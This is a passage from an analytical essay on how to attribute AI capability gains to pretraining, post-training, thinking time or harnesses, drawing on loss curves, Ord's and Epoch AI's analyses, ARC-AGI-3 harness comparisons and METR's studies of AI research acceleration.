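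However, pretraining may have improved even if an old and a new model have similar losses. If a developer matches the old model's loss with a smaller model, pretraining has become more efficient. The smaller model also costs less to run, so the developer can afford more attempts during reinforcement learning and more thinking time for users. Some of the later gains could then depend on an improvement in pretraining that a comparison of losses misses.

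Two base models with the same loss may also respond differently to the same post-training. In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments, it mattered whether school problems made up 1% of the training mix, and a change that small might barely affect the average loss on OpenAI's code. Shen and colleagues' chess results also depended on more than the loss.

Another complication, which Mowshowitz mentions as a concern, is that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so a tokenizer that puts more text into each token makes each prediction harder. If the newer tokens were 5% longer on this code, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a substantial improvement.

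Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte when tokenizers differ. This is

bits per byte = N·L/(B·ln 2),

where B is the length of the text in bytes. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.80 with tokens that average 4 bytes, and another has a loss of 1.00 with tokens that average 5 bytes. Both need about 0.29 bits per byte, so they predict the text equally well.

I think Mowshowitz is probably right about the main source of the score gains, because scores rose so much while loss stayed almost constant. The same result is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were pretrained equally well.

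### What else can change the loss

OpenAI's figures cover only its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose criticism Ivanov discusses, pointed out that recent models train with more focus on code, which could lower their loss on a code test without making them better at other things. OpenAI accepts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on so little code that their predictions of it are a poor guide to their general abilities, and the essay recommends using general text to compare them with modern models. Pachocki chose the code figures because OpenAI relies on them most today.

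Ivanov tested whether the kind of text matters by measuring the open models' losses on three mixtures: web pages, code and miscellaneous data. All the texts were newer than the models' training data. The three losses correlated strongly, and the 52% estimate hardly depended on which one Ivanov used. But each mixture combined three datasets, and correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker. OpenAI's test uses a single company's code, so it may be more sensitive to changes in training data than Ivanov's mixtures.

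Newer models might also predict the code better because it uses software libraries that became popular after older models finished training. And if OpenAI's models wrote some of the code, a newer model trained on similar output might predict that code unusually well. The developer could check for both effects by comparing losses on files of different ages and on files that people wrote without AI.

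Ord also suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out data. A small test text isn't necessarily a serious problem for comparing models, since they all predict the same tokens and an unusually hard passage raises all their losses. But it would be if the text resembled something that only the newer models had trained on.

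Anthropic's figures provide a partial check because they come from a different company and a different text. Faisal reports Kaplan's warning that the two companies' curves can be compared only by shape, not height. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It later fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, or about 0.043 a year, which is about 2.4 times as fast. This simple comparison of endpoints suggests that pretraining accelerated at Anthropic too, so the acceleration is less likely to be purely an artefact, but it doesn't support a sevenfold acceleration.

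Losses also have an unknown floor, since some of the choices in any text are unpredictable. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, GPT-4 was 0.31 above it and GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.16 above it, so OpenAI has removed about half of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, OpenAI has removed only about a quarter. OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't know the floor, and expects that as models approach it, smaller falls in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. A straight line through a plot of scores against losses could therefore underestimate the next model's score.

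Even if the fall in loss is real, scale may not have caused it, since better data and model recipes also improve pretraining, as in the experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance on two standard sets of text halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train. According to 机器之心, Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for this and considers loss a much better guide to ability than total training compute.

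A developer can use a scaling curve for its old recipe to separate the effect of more compute from that of better data and algorithms. Suppose the old base model has a loss of 0.91, and the new one, trained with ten times the compute, has a loss of 0.80. If the curve predicts that the old recipe would reach 0.86 with that much compute, then compute accounts for 0.05 of the drop, and better data and algorithms account for the other 0.06.

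The developer's choices can also make a base model look worse than it is. Kaplan lists several ways to raise the measured loss without harming the finished product, such as changing how the learning rate decays at the end of pretraining or adding other training objectives. He raises this as a problem for OpenAI's proposal to limit development by loss, because customers don't pay for a low loss and a developer would lose little by letting it rise. A raised loss could also lead an evaluator to credit post-training with an ability that the base model already had. Moving some ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage would have the same effect. An evaluator should ask what the developer did between the last loss measurement and the start of post-training, and whether any next-token training continued after that.

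## Separating prompts, tools and thinking time from training

Prompts, tools and thinking time do not affect a base model's loss, but they affect almost every other score, usually in the newer model's favour. The newer model reasons for longer than its predecessor and runs in software designed for it, and its developer has had months to learn which prompts suit it. If an evaluator tests each model the way customers use it, the difference in scores combines the effect of training with the effects of prompts, tools and thinking time.

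Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has an optional extended thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. In Epoch AI's tests, it produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without this mode, and extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. The two models' best scores therefore reflect very different amounts of computation.

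### Scores at every budget

An evaluator can deal with this by plotting each model's score against the number of tokens it may use on a task. These results are invented.

| Tokens per task | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 38% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 38% | 75% |

Testing the old release at 1,000 tokens and the new one at 100,000 would show a gain of 45 points. At equal budgets, the gain is 2, 17 or 37 points, depending on the budget. The new release is hardly better at quick answers, but it makes much better use of a large budget.

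The evaluator should also compare the models with each at its own best thinking budget, which here gives a gap of 75 − 38 = 37 points. Someone with a fixed amount to spend needs the equal-budget comparison. For a safety test, the comparison at best budgets matters more, because an attacker may be willing to pay for as much thinking as helps.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a way to draw such curves from a single set of runs. METR let each agent run up to a large token limit, then calculated its score at each smaller budget by counting runs that were still unfinished at that point as failures. This may understate scores at small budgets, because an agent told it has 8 million tokens may use them less sparingly than one told it has fewer.

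A larger model uses more compute per token, so if the two base models differ in size, the evaluator should draw a second set of curves with compute on the horizontal axis. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that models trained with more compute scored higher at any thinking budget, and that every model's score eventually levelled off. A model with a tenth of the training compute needed roughly 25 times as much compute per answer to make up for it. This ratio varied between tasks, with larger models gaining more from each token on long, hard ones, so an evaluator can't assume that it holds for an unfamiliar suite.

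### Ord's decomposition

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at equal budgets. Ord assumed that Anthropic had made the newer model by adding reinforcement learning to the older one.

Ord used Epoch AI's data to plot Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on each test against the average number of tokens it wrote at each thinking budget. With tokens on a logarithmic scale, the results lay close to a straight line, so each doubling of tokens raised the score by about the same amount. Ord then used the line to estimate what Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score with the number of tokens Claude 3.5 Sonnet had used. The difference between that estimate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the gain from reinforcement learning at an equal token budget. The remaining increase, up to Claude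 3.7 Sonnet's best score, is the gain from longer reasoning.

On the hardest problems in MATH (level 5), the first part was 6 points and the second, from thinking time, was 28, or 82% of the total. Ord repeated the calculation for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and for a mock version of the AIME.

| Test | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from thinking time |
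|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The reasoning on MATH was up to 30 times as long. A rise of 28 points over a 30-fold increase is about 19 points per tenfold increase, so the 6 points from reinforcement learning were about as much as doubling the tokens would add.

A straight line can't continue forever, because scores stay between 0% and 100%. This matters most for the mock AIME, where some scores are close to zero. Ord tried S-shaped curves instead and found that longer reasoning still contributed considerably more than reinforcement learning did at a fixed number of tokens.

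### A different answer from the same data

In an Epoch AI study, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain of o1. They attributed about half of the improvement to reasoning training and half to thinking time.

Ho and Berg attributed the whole difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking to training. But even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens. Ho and Berg mentioned this as a source of uncertainty but didn't adjust for it, while Ord adjusted for it. On Ord's line for MATH, two to three times the tokens correspond to about 6 to 9 points. If those points count as training, training's share rises from 6 of 34 points to between 12 and 15, or 35% to 44%, which is close to Ho and Berg's figure of half.

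Ho and Berg also used a different unit. They divided a compute-equivalent gain, with a central estimate of about tenfold, so an even split means that training and thinking time were each equivalent to about a threefold increase in pretraining compute. Because they converted scores to compute with an S-shaped curve, a point near the top of the scale represents more compute than one in the middle, and shares of compute may not match shares of points.

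### What the older model could have done with more tokens

Ord's calculation has the same structure as the four-model grid, but with the token budget as one factor. One of the four scores is missing. Here x is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on MATH level 5.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's usual length | About 30 times the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | x | not measured |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | x + 6 | x + 34 |

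Ord changed the model first and the token budget second. If an evaluator increased the budget first, the result would depend on how much Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained from the extra tokens. If it gained nothing, because it had never learned to reason at such length, changing the model would account for all 34 points. Training's share would then be 100%, compared with 18% in Ord's order. Averaging the two orders would give training 20 points, or 59%.

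Claude 3.7 Sonnet learned to use extended thinking through reinforcement learning, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*. Ord also describes reinforcement learning as teaching the model to use long reasoning productively. This is the main weakness of the claim that most of the gain came from thinking time, because most of the 28 points may have required both the training and the thinking tokens. Ord's figures are still the right ones for someone who wants to know how much of the improvement depends on paying for thinking tokens with every answer.

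An evaluator could fill in the missing score by having the older model use the tokens in another way, such as answering each problem 30 times and submitting the most common answer. If that raised its score by 10 points, training would account for 24 of the 34 points in the second order, and the interaction would shrink from 28 points to 18.

### Whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the starting point

Anthropic hasn't said which model it built Claude 3.7 Sonnet from. Ho and Berg found the assumption plausible because Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking turned off as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet end in April 2024 and the data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet end in November 2024, so the later model must have learned from some newer text.

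Ord argues that an improved base model would only strengthen the conclusion, because some of the 6 points would then come from pretraining and fewer from reinforcement learning. He is right about the 6 points, but a better base model could also have made long reasoning more productive, and then some of the 28 points would depend on pretraining too.

Anthropic had also already post-trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, partly by reinforcement learning on a written set of principles, so it was not a base model in the usual sense. Ord's numbers therefore cover only one additional round of post-training and don't measure how much post-training contributed overall.

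A developer could do much better. Anthropic tested six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet during development, including an early one with minimal fine-tuning, and ran them with and without extended thinking where possible. Anthropic could have used token counts for each snapshot to draw the curves Ord wanted at several stages of post-training.

Applying these shares to other kinds of task is also risky. Ho and Berg compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts across Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of them. Reasoning models gained little on tasks such as guessing where a photograph was taken or writing fiction. Mathematics is unusually suitable for reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers.

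### Replies about cost

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates how quickly reinforcement learning itself improves scores. In OpenAI's charts of o1's AIME results, 100 times as much thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that matching the gain from 100 times the thinking would take about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning. As a check, Ord compared later models' curves and found that o3, after roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, needed about a third as many tokens for the same score.

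Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, but considers the 10,000-fold figure poorly supported. The figure rests on slopes read from a few points, and the choice of training algorithm can change such slopes a lot. In an experiment with much less compute, one method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning also lets models do some tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of thinking. On those tasks, the older model's curve would stay at zero at every budget.

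Epoch AI's other objection is that a given level of ability soon becomes cheaper to reach. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million, but its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, the same range that *The Price of Progress* (2025) found for several kinds of benchmark.

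If a newer model needs fewer tokens for the same score, it has improved at an equal token budget, and extra thinking can't explain the gain. Falling prices are much weaker evidence of improvement, because *The Price of Progress* attributes them partly to competition and better hardware, neither of which changes the model. Epoch AI also cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which may exaggerate the trend.

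Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that models may use more tokens simply because they are doing larger tasks. Suppose a person charges $100 for a one-hour task and $1,000 for a ten-hour task. If an old model costs $2 to run on the first task and a new model costs $20 to run on the second, the cost has risen tenfold but is still 2% of the person's price. If the new model instead costs $20 to run on the one-hour task, the share has risen to 20%, and the model's better results come from extra thinking.

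Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind. It illustrates the argument with invented curves, so this remains a conjecture. Ord accepts the same test in a related essay on the cost of AI agents. If the tasks agents could complete became three times as long each year and the cost of completing them also tripled, agents would cost the same relative to a person. Ord fears that costs are growing faster than that.

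A single token limit for a whole suite can be too low for long tasks. Ten thousand tokens might be more than enough for an algebra problem but far too few to repair a large program. It is better to set each task's limit in proportion to the time or number of steps people need, then compare models at several multiples of that limit.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 stops a model on any level after five times as many moves as people typically need. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the designers tested whether people could work out the games without instructions. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished every level on first seeing it. They also required that random moves solve a level less than once in 10,000 tries.

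The score for a level depends on the number of moves:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²,

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of moves the model made. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline therefore gets only 25% for the level, and one that doesn't finish gets nothing. Later levels count for more in a game's total.

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps the notes a model writes in its visible replies but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning between moves and replaces older parts of a long record with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

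| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. On games it solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, so a larger token budget doesn't explain the higher score. OpenAI found the same thing in an earlier experiment with Sol, which scored about three times as high while using a sixth of the output tokens.

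The effort settings are a poor guide to spending. With the Standard harness, the run with no reasoning effort cost almost twice as much as the run at maximum effort, perhaps because a model that plans badly makes more moves. An evaluator who treated the settings as budgets would therefore put these two runs in the wrong order. ARC Prize ran each setting only once, so small differences such as 98.4% against 98.6% mean little.

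The scoring squares the ratio of moves, which may make the difference between the harnesses look larger than it is. A model that finished every level with 26% more moves than the human baseline would score 63%. But wasted moves probably don't explain the whole difference. If ARC Prize ran all 80 public and semi-private games in all six settings, there were 480 combinations, and Astra solved only 167 of them with both harnesses. Since it did so well with the Provider Adapter, it must have left many games unfinished with the Standard one.

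The 37-point difference can't be attributed to pretraining or post-training, because neither changed. The comparison with Sol on the Standard harness, 7.8% against 62.7%, involves different weights, but it combines every difference between the two models. The Standard harness requires a model to write useful notes. Astra invented a compact notation for planned changes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". It might have learned to take such notes through reinforcement learning on long tasks, or a better base model might have made it better at working out the rules.

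The 99.9% is no easier to interpret, because a high score with the Provider Adapter may partly reflect how well post-training prepared the model for that harness. A score for Sol under the same conditions would help. OpenAI's test with similar settings gave Sol 38.3%, but it used the public games, which may differ in difficulty from the semi-private ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the semi-private games as much harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy says the public ones are harder. To find out which stage of training mattered, OpenAI would have to test the old and new base models, each with the old and new post-training, on both harnesses, for a total of eight scores.

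A good harness can also make up for differences between models. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level in a harness that Nvidia built. An evaluator who saw only each model's score in its best harness might conclude that training had made Opus 5 and Astra equally good at these games.

### METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

A different harness doesn't always change the score much. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Critics suspected that METR's own harnesses were lowering models' scores, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put a lot of work into their programming tools, Claude Code and Codex. METR published a test of this in February 2026.

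METR's simplest harness, ReAct, lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. Before each step in Triframe, another METR harness, one copy of the model writes advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct with a better tool for editing files, and Claude Code can start additional agents to search or plan. Both come with much longer instructions than METR's harnesses.

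METR compared the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code and ReAct harnesses, and of GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. To estimate the uncertainty, it used bootstrapping, resampling the results at random many times and recalculating the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor was the gain from a better harness in METR's 2024 study of GPT-4.

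Each model had the same token budget in both harnesses, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code was still rising near the limit, so METR repeated that test with 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed. METR also read the transcripts of tasks on which the companies' harnesses did much worse, and found that its scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. It corrected those scores, which could otherwise have made the harnesses look worse than they were.

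The result doesn't prove that the harnesses are equally good, since the test could have missed a moderate difference. The companies' tools may also have been at a disadvantage because they are designed for working alongside a person. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user to reply. METR also tested GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, a version that might suit Codex better. However, METR doubts that using it would have more than doubled the time horizon.

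METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. If so, testing both models with ReAct would favour Opus 4.5. The much larger effect on ARC-AGI-3 probably arose because the Standard harness removed something OpenAI's models had learned to rely on. An evaluator should look for that kind of mismatch before spending time on more elaborate software.

### Rules for a fair comparison

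The evaluator should put the same effort into prompting every model, including the old release and any base models, for example ten versions of the prompt or two working days for each. Equal effort is especially important because developers often train models to do what good prompts used to elicit. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that written-out reasoning began as a technique that outsiders applied to GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built it into o1. If an evaluator gives an old model only the question and compares it with a model trained to reason, they will credit post-training with some gains that a better prompt would have produced.

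Evaluators should also develop prompts and harnesses on different tasks from the ones they use for scoring. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the other public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of the game TR87 from 0% to 97.1%, but the model's score on another game, BP35, stayed at 0%. Reporting only the TR87 result would be very misleading. In a suite of games, evaluators should reserve whole games for scoring, because a harness tuned on the first levels of a game already contains hints about the later ones. Once scoring starts, nobody should change the prompt or harness for any model.

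The evaluator should report the limits on tokens, moves and tool calls, and also what each model actually used, because runs can exceed the stated limits. ARC Prize's testing policy, for example, sets a maximum of $10,000 per run, but every Astra run in the table cost more. The evaluator should also report how many attempts ended because they reached a limit. If the new model hit its limit on 2% of tasks and the old one on 30%, some of the measured gain may disappear when both have a larger budget, so the evaluator should repeat the test with one before attributing the gain to training.

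## What can be inferred from public releases

Anyone can test a model once it is released, but outsiders can't vary one stage of its training at a time. They seldom see the base model or know how much compute its training used, and developers change several things in every release.

Outsiders look at when scores began to rise faster, and on which tasks. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and developers began to use much more of it in late 2024. If reinforcement learning caused the gains since then, progress should have sped up at about that time, mainly in mathematics and programming. Larger pretraining runs should raise scores more evenly across tasks, including tests of knowledge. These predictions are loose because developers also choose pretraining data to improve mathematics and programming.

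### When progress sped up

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures.

| Measure | What it covers | Best-predicting trend |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| METR's time horizon | Length of tasks a model completes half the time | Separate lines |
| Mathematics index | Several mathematics benchmarks | Separate lines |
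| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks | One straight line |

The mathematics index had to combine tests of different difficulty that not every model had taken. Epoch AI used a formula from educational testing, in which the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the results together puts every model on one scale.

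Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure: a single straight line, a pair of lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, and five curves that can steepen over time. The steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

A flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For its own index, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. It then added the next model and repeated the process until none were left. It compared the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months, a period it had chosen in advance. It also checked whether leaving out any one data point would change which curve predicted best.

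On three of the measures, reasoning models started with a jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Epoch AI plots the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, so on that measure the faster slope means the horizon doubled in a third to half the time. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact rate.

The timing fits reinforcement learning and longer thinking equally well, since both arrived within a few months of each other. Better pretraining may also have contributed. Developers choose which base models to turn into reasoning models. If they chose their best new ones, better pretraining would have raised the line for reasoning models and left the weaker base models on the other line.

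### Why WeirdML might be different

In WeirdML V2, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Progress on it didn't accelerate, and Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on working under such tight limits. If so, post-training has helped most on the kinds of tasks developers trained models to do, and those gains may not carry over well to unfamiliar ones.

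A program marks the WeirdML tasks too, so being easy to check evidently isn't enough for a task to show the acceleration. But the limits may have hidden a real improvement, because a model that has learned to debug code over dozens of attempts can't show much of that skill in five. An outsider could test this by giving old and new models the same tasks with tools and more attempts. If the newer models then pulled further ahead, the limits would be at least part of the explanation.

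Epoch AI also warns that it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. If the number of models per year and the scatter around the line stay the same, the standard error of a slope is proportional to T^(−3/2), where T is the length of the record. The Epoch Capabilities Index has about two and a half years of data from before the first reasoning models. With only one year, the earlier slope would be about four times as uncertain as with two and a half, and a doubling of the slope could easily go unnoticed.

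### OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times

An industry-wide trend can hide differences between companies. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looked at companies separately and found that this acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. The scores of Anthropic's models did not accelerate until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast.

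The frontier improves only as fast as the company in the lead, so it doesn't become four times as fast when two companies each double their pace. Suppose OpenAI's scores go from rising 7 points a year to rising 14, and a year later Anthropic's go from rising 8 points a year to rising 16. The best score then rises by 14 points a year while OpenAI leads and by 16 once Anthropic overtakes it, so Anthropic's acceleration changes which company leads but barely changes the frontier's speed.

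Most people attribute OpenAI's acceleration to reinforcement learning on reasoning, and Anthropic's to AI systems that now help with AI research. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's shouldn't be the same reinforcement learning speed-up, arriving later. If so, post-training would be the main source of the gains at both companies.

Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning to teach Claude 3.7 Sonnet extended thinking by February 2025, well before its models' scores accelerated. If reinforcement learning explains the acceleration, the scale of that training must matter more than its introduction. That is plausible, but Anthropic hasn't published how much reinforcement learning it used for each release, so outsiders can't check whether the amount jumped when the scores accelerated.

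### Whether AI research assistance was the cause

The main evidence for the other explanation comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. Its central measurement, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

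METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thinks a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

That reasoning doesn't prove nostalgebraist wrong. OpenAI's faster rate of progress also continued after 2024, although coding agents were at first too weak to have done much of the research. If scaling up reinforcement learning caused a lasting change at OpenAI, it could have done the same at Anthropic. OpenAI also says that AI has helped design its recent models. If such help were enough to double the rate of progress, we might expect OpenAI's scores to accelerate a second time. That may still happen, or it may already have happened in models OpenAI hasn't released.

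Both explanations can also be partly right. METR, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, allows that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI assistance kept it going.

Even if METR's 80% is correct, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from pretraining and how much from post-training. AI agents can clean pretraining data, test model designs or write practice problems for reinforcement learning, and the 80% covers all of these. METR had access to internal measurements of both stages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

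The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent doubling would be a return to normal. METR also warns that the index consists of easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

### A steeper line or a single jump

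In 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its previous largest, Opus. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's data and suggests that scores jumped with Mythos, then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. If so, part of what looks like faster research is the effect of one larger model, and scale accounts for more of the gains.

With so few models, a jump is hard to tell from a change of slope. dprkay gives the recent trend as 29 AECI points a year, which at METR's ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. After a year, a model would be about 14 points above the old trend whether progress had followed the steeper line or had jumped 14 points once and then continued at the old rate. Only scores from models released during that year or later can distinguish the two. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump with no change of slope, but dprkay's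 combination of a jump and a change of slope fits the points quite well.

Unreleased models make this harder for outsiders. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate, but thinks the internal models rule that out. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. A company releases only some of the models it trains, and the release dates depend on competition, safety testing and how long post-training takes. A change in any of these can alter the public trend even if models keep improving at the same rate.

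### Knowledge, mathematics and following instructions

Comparing kinds of task avoids some of these problems with dates. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how well a model can be expected to do after post-training, given the compute used to pretrain its base model. They combined about 5,000 existing sets of results for open models with more than 2,000 new ones. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models fall below at a given amount of pretraining compute, using the curve

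q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + βz).

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the compute, y₀ is the lowest score, L is the height of the rise above it, and a and β set where the rise happens and how steep it is. The researchers call this curve a capability boundary.

Base models already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge. At the same compute, they scored well below it on the hardest MATH problems and on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Post-training therefore seems to have added little to the models' knowledge but a lot to their ability to solve mathematics problems and follow instructions.

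The researchers also fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the boundary kept rising, so the same pretraining compute led to better scores over time.

A separate analysis used model size instead of compute. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The latest small models nearly matched large ones in mathematics but remained clearly behind in knowledge.

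Post-training may not explain the whole rise in mathematics, even though the models didn't get bigger, because developers have also trained small models on far more text. Pretraining a model of the same size on 30 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion takes 30 times the compute. When the researchers compared models by compute, the mathematics boundary rose mainly for those with the most compute, with little sign of improvement at the lower end. Longer pretraining may have been necessary for the newer post-training to work so well.

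### Why these comparisons are only suggestive

The base models differ from the models on the boundary in more than post-training. They come from different developers who used different data, and a developer with enough money for good post-training probably also prepared its pretraining data carefully. Zhang, Jin and colleagues don't claim that compute is the only cause of the scores, and they note that an under-represented family of models could lie above their boundary.

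Choosing the top of the range also creates a gap. Suppose post-training added nothing on average, but the scores of post-trained versions were normally distributed around the base model's score with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 98th percentile would still be about 10 points above the base model. This effect should also appear on MMLU-Pro, where the gap is small, so the contrast between benchmarks is more convincing than the size of any one gap. But the effects of post-training may vary more on mathematics, which would produce a larger gap there without a larger average benefit.

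Some of the gap in mathematics and instruction following may also come from answer format, as in the experiments that gave every model the same practice. Contamination could also contribute. The researchers tested for it by checking whether models released after the 2025 AIME did better on that competition than their scores on an older set of mathematics problems predicted. The difference was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15, 90 models). Even a clear result would have applied only to those questions, since models can practise competition mathematics without seeing them.

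Thousands of public models can't replace a controlled experiment like the four-model grid if the developers with the best base models also tend to have the best post-training.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In 2025, OpenAI unintentionally came close to running an experiment that separates the effects of training scale from those of post-training. Early that year it released GPT-4.5, an unusually large model. GPT-5 followed in August and did better on many tasks, including coding and search, yet Epoch AI estimates that its final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue the growth of earlier generations.

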